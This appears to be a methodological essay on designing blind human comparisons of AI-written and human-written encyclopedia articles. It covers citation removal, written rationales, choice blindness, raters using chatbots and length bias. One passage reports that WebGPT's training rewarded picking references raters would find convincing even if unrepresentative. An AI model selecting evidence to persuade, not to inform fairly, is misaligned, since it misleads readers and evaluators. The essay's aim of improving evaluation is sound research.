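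In the encyclopedia study, if coin flips decided which article went on which side, an unbiased rater would have about a 2% chance of choosing the same side in at least nine of ten comparisons. Among 30 such raters, there is nearly an even chance that at least one would show a count that lopsided. A lopsided count is a reason to check a rater's reading times and written reasons, but it is not enough on its own to justify excluding the rater.

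### Cues that travel with the text

Randomising the order keeps position bias from consistently favouring one article, because each article is equally likely to appear on the left or the right. It doesn't control for features of the articles themselves. If the model's article has more subheadings, a rater who likes subheadings will choose it on either side, and a test for position bias won't detect that preference.

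Randomising the order doesn't stop length or a recognisable style from influencing raters, because both move with the article. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* randomised the placement on every trial, and its expert readers were still less likely to choose prompted excerpts that an AI detector had flagged. Footnotes also move with the article, but researchers can remove them before anyone reads it.

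## Why remove the citations, and what is lost?

If only the human-written reference articles in the encyclopedia study have footnotes, or only the model's articles do, a rater can guess after two or three pairs which article is the human one, and the study is no longer blind.

Footnotes also make an article look well researched, whether or not the sources support the text. When OpenAI announced its WebGPT model, it wrote that answers with citations often have "an air of authority", which can hide the model's basic errors.

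Removing the citations at least partly solves both problems. But it also takes away the easiest way to check an article's facts, and some writers would say that citations are part of the writing.

### The WebGPT comparison

WebGPT answered questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It collected passages from web pages and wrote an answer of about a paragraph, with numbered references to the passages. Nakano and colleagues compared these answers with two kinds of human answer.

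The first kind of answer came from people hired to research and write them with the same browser as the model. Their answers and WebGPT's both had references, and raters used the detailed procedure described earlier. WebGPT won 56% of the time, with ties counted as half a win.

The second comparison was with the highest-voted answer on Reddit. Reddit users rarely cite anything, so numbered references would have shown raters which answer was WebGPT's. The researchers removed all citations from WebGPT's answers, hired new raters and gave them only a page of instructions. These raters preferred WebGPT's answer 69% of the time.

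| | Against hired writers | Against Reddit answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the human answers | Paid writers with the model's browser | Forum users |
| WebGPT's citations | Kept | Removed |
| Raters | Familiar with the detailed procedure | New |
| Top priority in the instructions | Unsupported claims | None given |
| WebGPT's win rate | 56% | 69% |

The 13-point gap between WebGPT's 56% against the hired writers and its 69% against the Reddit answers doesn't measure the effect of removing citations, because the opponents, raters, instructions and citations all changed at once. The first group of raters penalised claims without support, while the second couldn't see what supported WebGPT's claims. This is also a problem for putting the two results on one scale. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 56% is a lead of 0.24 and 69% a lead of 0.80, so the hired writers should beat the Reddit answers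 about 64% of the time, but that estimate assumes both groups were judging the same thing.

Nakano and colleagues thought the 56% was the more meaningful figure, partly because minimal instructions leave the raters' criteria unclear, and partly because facts are hard to judge without references. Even with a search engine, checking them often takes expertise. The new raters were told to look up any claim that wasn't obvious and warned that answers might contain invented information, but the researchers mention that raters found subtle false statements hard to spot. The accuracy ratings in the Reddit comparison probably depended a good deal on how plausible each answer sounded.

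The blinding was also incomplete. WebGPT's style still differed from that of Reddit users. The researchers removed citations from WebGPT's answers but left links in some Reddit answers and told raters not to open them. A human answer that relied on a link may have looked unfinished beside a model answer with no visible gaps.

The researchers' last objection is to the forum answers used for comparison. People go to that forum for an original, simplified explanation, which the researchers did not want to measure. Many questions there also get only a few low-effort answers, so the top-voted answer may sometimes be the only one.

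Removing the citations was still right for that comparison, because they would have revealed which answer was the model's in nearly every pair. The 69% result is decent evidence that people preferred WebGPT's explanations to casual forum answers, but poor evidence that those explanations were more accurate.

To measure the effect of citations, a study has to change only the citations. In the encyclopedia study, a random half of the raters could see the footnotes, and the other half judged the same pairs without them. Each half made only 150 comparisons, so the study could miss a small effect.

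### Do citations win votes?

The best experiment on this question measured trust, which isn't quite the same as preference. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people from Prolific each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers were at most three sentences long. The researchers randomized whether a person's answers came with no citations, one or five, and whether the citations were real search results or links taken from other people's questions.

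Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than real ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

People checked citations in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or just under 10%, even though they only had to move the mouse over a citation's number to see its web address. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. Answers with random citations that people had checked got an average trust rating of 7.55 out of 10, not clearly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. So a bad citation seems to raise trust mainly when people don't check it. But people who check may already be suspicious, so the checking itself may not have lowered their trust.

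A reader who trusts an article more won't necessarily think it is better written. Actual votes between two texts are available from Search Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous AI systems and choose one. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 of these votes using a Bradley–Terry model that included features of the answers. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so an answer with one standard deviation more citations should win about 55% of the time if the two are otherwise equal. The coefficient for length was 0.334, which gives 58%.

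They then used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations were associated with nearly as many extra votes as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

That looks bad for readers, but Miroyan and colleagues point out that the analysis is only correlational. A system that searches more widely may find better material and also attach more links, some of them irrelevant, in which case its answers would win because of the material rather than the links.

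Other data suggest the opposite. SciArena is a platform where people compare AI answers to scientific questions, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analyzed its votes, controlling for the answers' length and content. An extra standard deviation of citations lowered an answer's win rate by 3.6 percentage points, while more diverse citations raised it by 1.8. In a second dataset, ResearchQA, diversity raised it by 11.7 points. Perhaps people who read scientific answers are less impressed by a long string of references, or find it annoying to read around.

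Citations can also give readers a good reason to vote against an article. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), readers compared human-written and AI-written fact-checking articles without knowing that AI had written some of them. Some readers counted "non-reputable citations" against the human-written ones. A weak source is a fault in a fact-check, and removing the citations would have hidden it.

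The effect of footnotes on raters' choices seems to vary in both size and direction, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount per footnote. If they remove the footnotes, they don't need to estimate the effect.

Miroyan and colleagues hid the citations in one of their comparisons to avoid biasing the votes. On a general chat website, they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search against the same model without it. The version with search won 143 times and lost 156 times, with 245 ties. When users asked for a specific fact, however, the version with search did clearly better, even though voters couldn't see its citations.

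### What happens with automated judges

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested whether citations sway language models acting as judges. It used 200 pairs of answers to questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one article. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one also had source labels or similar signs of evidence, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

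Added length didn't explain the effect. Source labels alone influenced the judges much more than the text of the evidence alone, so the judges seem to have responded to the appearance of a source.

The researchers also tried telling the judges to ignore citations. The strictest instructions stopped them from choosing a worse answer because of its citations, but the judges then declared ties between answers that differed in quality. In these pairs, both answers were correct, but one left out a step of the reasoning, and two people had nearly always preferred the complete one. It worked better to have the model first rewrite both answers in a common form without the citations, keeping the reasoning and any gaps in it, and then compare the results. This method picked the better answer in at least 96.5% of cases.

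This does not show that people behave the same way, since someone who has read both articles is unlikely to call them equal just because the instructions mention footnotes. It does fit the earlier argument that removing a distraction is safer than asking raters to ignore it.

### Removing citations cleanly

Researchers can easily delete footnote numbers, bracketed names and dates, the reference list and sections such as "Further reading", and turn linked words into plain text. In Wikipedia articles, they must also delete notices such as "citation needed".

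Researchers who remove citations should leave nothing in their place. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a test of whether language models can identify a text's author, replaced web addresses with placeholders. That suits its purpose, but a rater who keeps seeing the word "link" in the middle of a sentence knows that the article had sources. The same test kept citations in the body of the text and counted how often authors cited themselves, since that can reveal who they are. For raters comparing articles, a phrase like "as I argued in an earlier book" is an obvious sign of a human author.

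Deleting a citation can also damage the sentence around it. *CiteWorth* (2021) describes a dataset for training models to recognise which sentences need a citation. The dataset could not contain any trace of the original citations, or the models could have learned to look for those traces. Simply deleting the citations left stray punctuation and dangling words such as "see", "of" and "by". *CiteWorth* used rules to catch these, and dropped any paragraph with a citation in the middle of a sentence.

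Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, reports a manual check of 1,000 sentences cleaned in this way. The cleaning introduced errors in 1.1% of them, and 1.9% still showed that a citation had been there. Simply deleting the citations gave worse results.

Those rates are low for a dataset of over a million sentences, but less comforting for an article. Suppose that forty sentences in an article had footnotes and that each has a 1.9% chance of keeping a trace. The chance of at least one trace is

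1 − 0.981⁴⁰ ≈ 54%

and the chance of at least one cleaning fault, worked out in the same way, is about 36%. The real figures could be higher, because researchers can't drop a difficult paragraph from an article that people are about to judge. With only 200 articles in the encyclopedia study, it makes sense for someone to read every one after the software has finished.

Phrases such as "according to" need a human decision. Take these two sentences:

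- According to the company's records, the canal opened in 1869.
- According to Gamal Abdel Nasser, who nationalised the canal, 120,000 workers died digging it.

The opening phrase of the first sentence can be removed because nobody disputes the date. Removing "According to Gamal Abdel Nasser" from the second would present a politician's claim as an established fact, so that phrase should stay, even if it makes the article seem slightly better researched. A workable rule is to delete a mention of a source only if the sentence makes the same claim without it.

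Both articles in a pair need the same treatment. In *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (2025), an automated judge scored articles by AI systems and articles taken directly from Wikipedia, and the human articles scored poorly. The Wikipedia articles still contained raw markup, disjointed text, tables and lists, which the researchers think may have lowered their scores. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the models wrote better than Wikipedia's editors.

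Removing citations by the same rules can still affect one article more than the other. If the reference article had forty footnotes and the model's article had two, nearly all the awkward wording left by the removal will be in the reference article. Someone who doesn't know which article is which should repair this wording in both, changing as little as possible. The researchers can then show the cleaned articles one at a time to a few people outside the study and ask whether anything seems to be missing. If people say yes much more often for the reference articles, those articles need more repair.

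### Is sourcing part of good writing?

A serious objection to removing citations is that sourcing is part of writing an encyclopedia article well. A good writer decides which claims need support, finds a good source for each and makes clear which ones are in dispute. Verifiability, the requirement that readers can check statements against sources, is one of Wikipedia's core policies. On this view, raters can't properly judge an article without its footnotes, because they can't see how its claims are supported.

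The usual reply is that researchers can score the sourcing separately. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang did this for four AI search engines in early 2023. Raters scored each answer for fluency and helpfulness, then checked its citations. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

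Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have worse citations. Liu and colleagues suspect that some engines copied closely from the pages they cited, which made the sentences easy to support but less fluent and relevant. Asking raters only which answer was better would have hidden this conflict and probably favoured the engines with weaker sourcing.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) found a similar conflict in a more controlled study, *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*. They had GPT-4 build an answer from direct quotations and then rewrite it more and more freely. They also tested a plain list of extracts and one commercial system. Moving from extracts to free writing raised perceived usefulness by as much as 200%, but it cut the share of properly cited sentences by as much as 50% and made the citations take up to three times as long to check.

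These systems are old, and newer ones may cite better. But the conflict isn't entirely due to the model, because a sentence that combines several sources is often more useful than a quotation and harder to check.

*COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) also scored writing and citations separately. Readers compared blog posts that people had written with help from one of two AI systems, judging fluency, interest, logic and coherence, while software scored the citations. Readers generally preferred one system's posts on fluency and interest, and both systems scored 0.84 out of 1 on citations. Because the scores were separate, the researchers could tell that the more appealing posts weren't worse sourced.

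Scoring citations separately answers most of the objection. It can miss some of the skill in deciding what needs a source, since an article that cites sources only for obvious claims could still get a perfect score. But if the researchers leave attributions in the text, such as a phrase telling the reader that a death toll comes from a politician, raters can still see the part of sourcing that is most clearly writing.

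Removing the footnotes and scoring the sources separately seems right when the question is which article is better written. But an editor deciding which article to publish should see the footnotes, because an article with no usable sources would fail on Wikipedia however well it read.

### Studies that keep the citations

The case for removal is also weaker when both texts come from AI systems, because neither has a human author for the footnotes to reveal. The Wikipedia editors in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* saw each article beside the passages it cited, so they could compare claims with their sources without opening the web pages.

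In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, the raters of research reports also saw inline citations. Under their guidelines, they were supposed to check whether the citations were relevant and supported the claims around them, rather than count them. But nobody could check more than a few sources in the recommended 10 to 15 minutes per pair, so the raters may have judged the citations by how they looked.

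Removing citations makes no sense for some kinds of writing, such as the related-work section of a scientific paper. This section explains what earlier researchers found and how the new paper differs, and without citations readers could not tell whose findings it describes. In *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation* (2025), 16 experts compared drafts of such sections, and the faithfulness of the citations was a separate criterion.

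Researchers can also keep the citations but make them look alike. Each AI company formats its citations differently, so Search Arena showed some answers in the company's own format and others in a standard one. The format had no significant effect on votes. A common format hides which system wrote an answer, but raters can still see when one article has forty footnotes and the other has none.

Another option for the encyclopedia study is to have raters choose between the articles without citations, then show them the same articles with citations and ask whether they want to change their choice. The first choice would measure the writing, and the changes would give some idea of how much the sourcing matters to raters. The changes would probably understate its importance, since people don't like to contradict a choice they have just made.

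### When the false article reads better

Removing citations does the most harm when an article is wrong but reads well. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* reports that the most common errors were improper links between separate pieces of information, where each piece may be true but the model made up the connection.

Suppose one source on the Suez Canal describes a cholera outbreak among the workers, and another describes the steam dredgers the company brought in. The model writes that the company turned to machines because cholera had killed so many workers, when in fact it did so after losing its supply of forced labour. The false claim connects the two events, while the reference article may report them in separate paragraphs, so a rater who has only the two articles could easily say that the model's explains things better. A careful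 rater who also had the sources could see that neither one links the cholera to the dredgers.

How much this changes the win rate depends on how many errors raters notice. Suppose that 30 of the model's 100 articles contain a serious false statement. A rater who notices it always chooses the reference article, and otherwise the model's article wins 70% of the time. If raters with sources notice half of these errors, the model's win rate is

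0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 0.5 × 70% ≈ 60%

If raters without sources notice only a tenth, it is

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 0.9 × 70% ≈ 68%

Keeping the footnotes doesn't guarantee the lower figure. If raters check sources as rarely as the people in Ding and colleagues' experiment did, they will still miss most of the false statements, and the footnotes will make those statements look more reliable. Keeping citations protects against errors only when raters have time to check them and clear instructions to do so.

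Sources can also mislead a rater who does check. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training method rewarded the model for picking references that raters would find convincing, even if those references didn't fairly represent the evidence. An article could support every sentence about the canal with a real page and still leave out all the work of historians who disagree.

Fact-checking is better done by people other than the raters. At one minute per claim, checking forty claims in each of the 200 articles would take about 133 hours, more than the roughly 78 hours needed for the comparisons. Checking ten randomly chosen claims per article would take 33 hours. If an article had one false claim among its forty, this smaller check would miss it three times out of four, so it couldn't show that any particular article was accurate. But it would give a fair estimate of how often the model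 and the human writers get things wrong, which the researchers could report beside the win rate.

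## What do written reasons add?

A rater in the encyclopedia study can choose an article in a second, and the click doesn't show how much of the 3,000 words the rater read. Researchers therefore often ask for a written reason too, though at three minutes each, 300 reasons add 15 hours of work.

Written reasons can make raters read more carefully, let researchers audit the choices, and show what readers value. A study can achieve one of these without the others. For example, raters who expect to explain their choices may read more carefully even if nobody looks at what they write. But written reasons can show what readers value only if raters know why they preferred one article, and often they don't.

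### Three ways to give a reason

Suppose a rater prefers the model's article on the Suez Canal. The rationale could take any of these forms:

- **Free text:** "It was clearer and flowed better."
- **A quoted passage:** "From 1869, ships could reach Bombay without rounding Africa."
- **Free text with a quotation:** "It explains why the canal mattered before it describes the digging. The sentence about reaching Bombay 'without rounding Africa' told me at once what had changed."

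Free text lets raters give any reason, but what they write may not be useful. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, cite an early study in which many crowd workers who had to write comments submitted unhelpful text that was hard to filter out automatically.

Writing detailed reasons takes a long time. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology and law, to compare answers to questions and justify each choice in a paragraph. They collected 260 choices with justifications, covering 140 pairs of answers. The experts said they spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, although the answers were much shorter than an encyclopedia article.

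Quoting a passage is quicker than writing a reason, and a computer can check that the quotation appears in the source. In pilot tests, Kutlu and colleagues found that workers with no guidance on length quoted too little to explain their decision. Very long quotations would have hidden the important part, so they settled on two or three sentences.

But raters can't quote a passage to show that something is missing. In Kutlu and colleagues' study, workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search, and some who considered a page irrelevant just entered "N/A". A rater who thinks an article never explains why Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal would also have nothing to quote.

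The combined form, which Chakrabarty and Dhillon used, avoids this problem. Their experts wrote 126 words on average, and their general readers wrote 79. Both groups had the same instructions, but the general readers often left out the quotations. For the encyclopedia study, the rating website could require raters to highlight at least one passage before moving on.

### Reasons that nobody read

The best evidence that giving reasons makes people more careful comes from an experiment on search results. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) first reported it in *Why Is That Relevant?*, and Kutlu and colleagues later analysed it in more depth. Mechanical Turk workers read a description of what someone was searching for, then rated a web page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant".

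The researchers tested three designs on the same 700 pages and collected five judgements per page for each design, 10,500 in total. In the first design, workers only rated the page. In the second, they also copied a passage that supported their rating. In the third, one worker rated the page and quoted a passage, and four others then confirmed or changed the rating. To measure accuracy, the researchers reduced the ratings to "relevant" or "not relevant" and compared them with an existing set of trusted judgements.

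| | Rating only | Rating and quotation | Quotation, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single worker | 65% | 80% | 85% (with one reviewer) |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The researchers ignored the quotations when they calculated the middle column, so the improvement came only from asking for them. One worker who had to quote a passage was nearly as accurate as five who didn't have to.

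McDonnell and colleagues suggest that inventing a plausible reason for a random answer takes at least as much effort as doing the task properly. Workers may also be less tempted to cheat if they know someone can easily check their reasons. The experiment didn't test either explanation directly. Careless workers may also have avoided the design with quotations because it looked like more work for the same five cents. Kutlu and colleagues found that experienced workers did a similar share of the work in both designs, but the workers could still have differed in how careful they were.

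Workers who had done at least 20 tasks took only slightly longer when they had to give a quotation, averaging 29 seconds with one and 27 without. But only 8% of workers did that many tasks, and times fell more slowly with practice when workers had to quote. Raters in the encyclopedia study judge ten pairs each, so they would not get that much practice. Kutlu and colleagues also cite a study of film reviews in which highlighting the reasons for a judgement doubled the time it took.

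The evidence for free-text reasons is weaker. Kutlu and colleagues describe an image-labelling study in which asking for written justifications did not by itself improve accuracy. In another study, workers justified their answers and then reconsidered them after seeing an opposing argument. Accuracy generally rose, but spending the same money on more workers raised it further.

The 15-point improvement came from judging web pages for search, and it may not carry over to judging prose, which is a very different task. A page either has useful information about adopting a dog or it doesn't, so looking for a passage to quote is almost the same work as rating the page. The quality of an article depends on all 1,500 words, but a rater can find a good sentence in the opening paragraph without reading the rest. Asking for reasons probably still discourages raters from clicking without reading anything.

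### What raters write about

Rationales can show that two people noticed the same thing but valued it differently. In one of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's pairs, an expert preferred the second excerpt for its distinctive narrative voice, including its internet slang. A general reader found that excerpt's conversational style hard to follow and chose the first for its simple language. With only the votes, we might have thought the general reader hadn't noticed the voice.

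Another general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an excerpt imitating David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. That is a fair reason not to enjoy the excerpt, but it would be a poor reason to call the imitation inaccurate.

Written reasons can also show whether raters agree for the same reason. Two experts independently criticised an imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much. Their matching votes are more convincing than if one had disliked the explanations and the other the ending.

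Xu and colleagues compared 50 justifications from their experts with 50 optional comments from the raters in the WebGPT study. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the WebGPT raters 20 times. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and 6 WebGPT raters. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, but the WebGPT raters relied more than the experts on conciseness and specific details.

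The comparison shows only roughly how experts and other raters differ, because the two groups judged different questions, with answers from different models. The experts' justifications were also about three times as long, which left more space to mention accuracy.

Sometimes a rationale reveals a criterion the researchers never intended. In the experiment on search results, one reviewer marked down a page about adopting dogs because it was Australian and the searcher was probably American, although the description of the search didn't mention a country. If raters in a pilot of the encyclopedia study kept mentioning missing facts, the researchers would know the raters were judging coverage instead of writing, and could correct the instructions before the main study.

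### Defending a choice they did not make

People can give convincing reasons for choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces was more attractive. In some trials, they secretly switched the faces and asked people to explain why they had chosen the one they had rejected.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. The reasons they gave for the switched choices were no less emotional, detailed or confident than their other reasons, according to a report in The Psychologist. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

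The effect occurs with food and drink as well as faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents before asking them to try their choice again and explain it. People detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

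Wu used the same method with people comparing AI responses. Fifty raters from Prolific each judged 20 pairs and gave reasons for ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the page where they wrote their reasons showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their selection. Language models then classified the 200 reasons given for these switched responses, and Wu checked the classifications by hand.

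| What the rater wrote | Number of reasons |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 |
| Described the response they had really chosen | 69 |
| Described the switched response | 42 |
| Was too vague to match either | 71 |

Only 9% of the reasons pointed out the switch, and 39 of the 50 raters missed all four switches. One rater had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer became associated with the planet Venus. The page then showed a response that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the rater praised its "specific and accurate information".

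Written reasons still have some value. Of the 111 reasons that described one response without objecting to the switch, 62% described the one the rater had actually chosen. Some raters may also have noticed a switch without saying so, since nine who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

Wu's design made the switches hard to notice because the responses had at most 500 characters and raters couldn't see the other response while they wrote. In the encyclopedia study, both articles should stay on the screen with the chosen one clearly marked. Raters could then notice a mistaken click more easily, though the reason they wrote still might not be the real reason for their choice.

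An older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu also describes, is more worrying for studies that rely on rationales. People chose between four identical pairs of stockings, and the pair on the far right was almost four times as popular as the one on the far left. People explained their choices by differences that didn't exist, and nobody mentioned position. A rater who picks an article because it is on the left could similarly praise its clarity, so studies that collect rationales still need to randomise the order.

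Counting written reasons can't, alone, show what decided raters' choices. If 40% of raters mention clear organisation, it may have decided their choices, or it may just be an easy thing to say about an article they already liked. To find out whether subheadings matter, researchers could remove them from both articles for a random half of the raters and compare the two groups' choices.

### When explaining changes the choice

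Thinking about reasons can also change what people prefer. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who hadn't.

In Wilson and Schooler's second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. The researchers suggest that looking for reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, while evaluating many attributes can make the options seem more alike.

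The second study makes the result more believable, because the first had only 49 students and jam is a peculiar test of judgement. But disagreeing with experts isn't necessarily a mistake when the question is what someone likes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged that reflection might lead to better-informed preferences, but still thought it could do harm, because people often make satisfactory choices when they aren't asked to reflect.

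In the experiment on search results, by contrast, giving reasons made workers more accurate. One plausible explanation is that a worker can point to the sentence that makes a page relevant, while the taste of a jam is hard to put into words. Articles have both kinds of quality. A rater can easily point to a paragraph that repeats an earlier one, but may struggle to say why one writer's sentences are more pleasant to read than another's.

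Requiring reasons may therefore favour qualities that are easy to name, such as subheadings, short sentences and an opening summary. Suppose the model's article has all of these and would win 60% of the time if nobody had to explain. If one in ten of the raters who prefer the reference article switch because the model's article is easier to defend, the model's win rate becomes

60% + 0.1 × 40% = 64%

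Nobody has shown that this happens when people compare long articles. After learning that some of the preferred excerpts came from AI, one of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have passed over something more original. But that is another reason given after the fact, and learning that AI wrote some of the excerpts may have influenced it.

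Researchers can reduce the risk by telling raters whether they have to explain a choice only after they have made it. If the website asks about three of each rater's ten pairs at random, the raters still have an incentive to read every pair, and the writing takes 4.5 hours instead of 15. Some raters will probably prepare an explanation anyway. Researchers could test this directly by excusing half the raters from writing any reasons and comparing the two groups' win rates, though the encyclopedia study is too small to detect a shift of four points.

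### Raters who ask a chatbot

Writing reasons is tedious, so asking for them may also lead raters to use a chatbot. In the best-known estimate, Veselovsky and colleagues calculated in 2023 that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise a text. Summarising is an obvious use for a chatbot, so the figure may not apply to other tasks.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They suspected chatbot use if someone copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted something into every written answer, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Both groups had approval rates above 98%.

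The researchers couldn't confirm who had used a chatbot. Some people on Mechanical Turk may have admitted to it only because they were clicking at random, and Prolific users who retyped a chatbot's answer would have escaped notice. Even so, the gap is far too large to be chance and is another strong reason to avoid Mechanical Turk.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a much higher figure, from a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. Both results could be right, because participants in that study described their habits, while Xu and Malkin looked for chatbot use in a single survey.

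How much a chatbot damages the data depends on what the rater asks it to do. Someone who reads both articles, chooses one and has a chatbot tidy up the explanation has still made a valid choice. If the chatbot writes the explanation from scratch, the choice is still valid but the reasons aren't the rater's. If the chatbot also makes the choice, the study records a model's judgment instead of a person's.

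Suppose people prefer the model's article 60% of the time and chatbots prefer it 90% of the time. If 8% of the choices come from chatbots, the win rate is

0.92 × 60% + 0.08 × 90% ≈ 62%

If 84% do, it is about 85%. Agreement between raters would probably rise too, so the contaminated study could look more reliable than an uncontaminated one.

Asking for reasons may lead more raters to use a chatbot, but it also makes this easier to detect. A rater who only has to click can copy a chatbot's choice without leaving written evidence. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected chatbot answers were longer than the others, with a median of 31 words against 12, and more similar to each other in meaning. One person pasted "Ask ChatGPT", which comes from a button in the chatbot's window, and deleted it before submitting.

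Fast completion seems to be a poor sign that someone used a chatbot. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had seen text they attributed to a chatbot. Of those 44, 64% named unusually fast completion as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using a chatbot took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with about six, although that difference could be due to chance.

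Politely asking raters not to use AI adds no cost to a study. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, they flagged none of 50 people, compared with four of 50 without the request. The difference is small enough to be chance, and Velutharambath and colleagues warn that such a request might give some people the idea of using AI.

Blocking copy and paste is riskier. On Mechanical Turk it seemed to reduce chatbot use, but at least 27.5% of people may still have used one. Also, 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. In the encyclopedia study, a complete block would also stop raters from copying passages they want to quote. It makes more sense to allow pasting, record it, and check whether the pasted text came from one of the two articles.

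*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) describes a statistical method that needs no record of what people type. It scores workers by how much information their answers add beyond what a language model could supply. This is promising for labelling tasks, but in an article comparison it might penalise an honest rater whose taste matches a chatbot's.

### What an auditor can check

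Most checks on rationales are simple, and a computer can do several of them:

- **Does the quotation exist?** Search both articles for the quoted words, allowing for small typing errors.
- **Does it come from the right article?** If a rater praises a passage that appears only in the rejected article, one of the two answers is probably wrong.
- **Where in the article is it?** A rater who only ever quotes the opening may not have read further.
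- **Has the rater used the same reason before?** "B flows better" is believable once but not in ten pairs.
- **Could someone else match the reason to the article?** Remove the labels A and B, and ask a person which article the rater chose.

Openings often contain the passages most worth quoting, so a rater's habit of quoting the opening is only a reason to look at that rater's other answers. The same is true of a lopsided count of left-hand choices.

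The last check resembles one by Xu and colleagues, who removed the answer labels from their experts' justifications and had T5, an early language model, restore them. One version of the model restored 51% of the labels when it was given the correct pair of answers and 41% when it was given an unrelated pair. These results probably reflect the model's limits more than the quality of the justifications, and a person could do much better.

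If a person identifies the chosen article for a share *a* of the rationales, and simply guesses when the rationale is too vague, the share that are specific enough to identify it is

2*a* − 1

If the person is right 80% of the time, about 60% of the rationales are specific and the other 40% could describe either article.

An auditor can also use written reasons to find accidental clicks. One worker in Kutlu and colleagues' study rated a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, then quoted a passage about dogs that needed a home. A reviewer noticed the contradiction and corrected the rating. Across the study, reviewers corrected 82% of the wrong ratings they saw. In an article comparison, the auditor should ask the rater what they meant, because the auditor doesn't know which article the rater preferred.

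These checks mostly catch careless raters. A chatbot given both articles can quote accurately, choose passages from the second half and write a different reason for every pair. To detect chatbot use, researchers also need a record of what the rater typed and pasted.

Removing choices with weak rationales can create a new bias. Suppose the model's article wins 210 of 300 comparisons, and 60 rationales are too vague to match to an article. If 50 of those 60 raters chose the model's article, removing them reduces its win rate from 70% to

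160 / 240 ≈ 67%

Some of those raters may have read carefully and had trouble explaining themselves. An auditor who knows which article the model wrote might also be stricter with reasons for choosing that article. The researchers should set the exclusion rules in advance, hide who wrote each article from the auditor, and calculate the win rate with and without the excluded choices.

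## What sways raters despite all these controls?

Raters in the encyclopedia study can still respond to an article's length, phrases typical of chatbots or a tidy layout, even if they earn a fair wage, see the articles in a balanced order and without footnotes, and explain their choices. The model's article can also win just because the human article beside it is bad.

### The pull of a longer text

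People often prefer longer texts. For *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 106 people from Prolific either read responses or listened to them. Both groups rated longer responses higher, and the effect was stronger among readers. In *PRIMEAPE*, the preference was strongest in Hindi, where people judging relevance favoured the longer response 85.6% of the time.

A longer answer often contains more information, so neither result shows that people like length for its own sake. In Yang and colleagues' study, the intended winner was the longer answer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers could have been choosing based on either quality or length.

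Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths. They left each "excellent" answer unchanged and had the same model write a longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,100, the new version had to be about 1,900 words long. Twelve of the original lawyers then made 300 comparisons with the new versions. They had chosen the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original pairs, when it was longer, but chose it in 43.7% of the new comparisons, when it was shorter.

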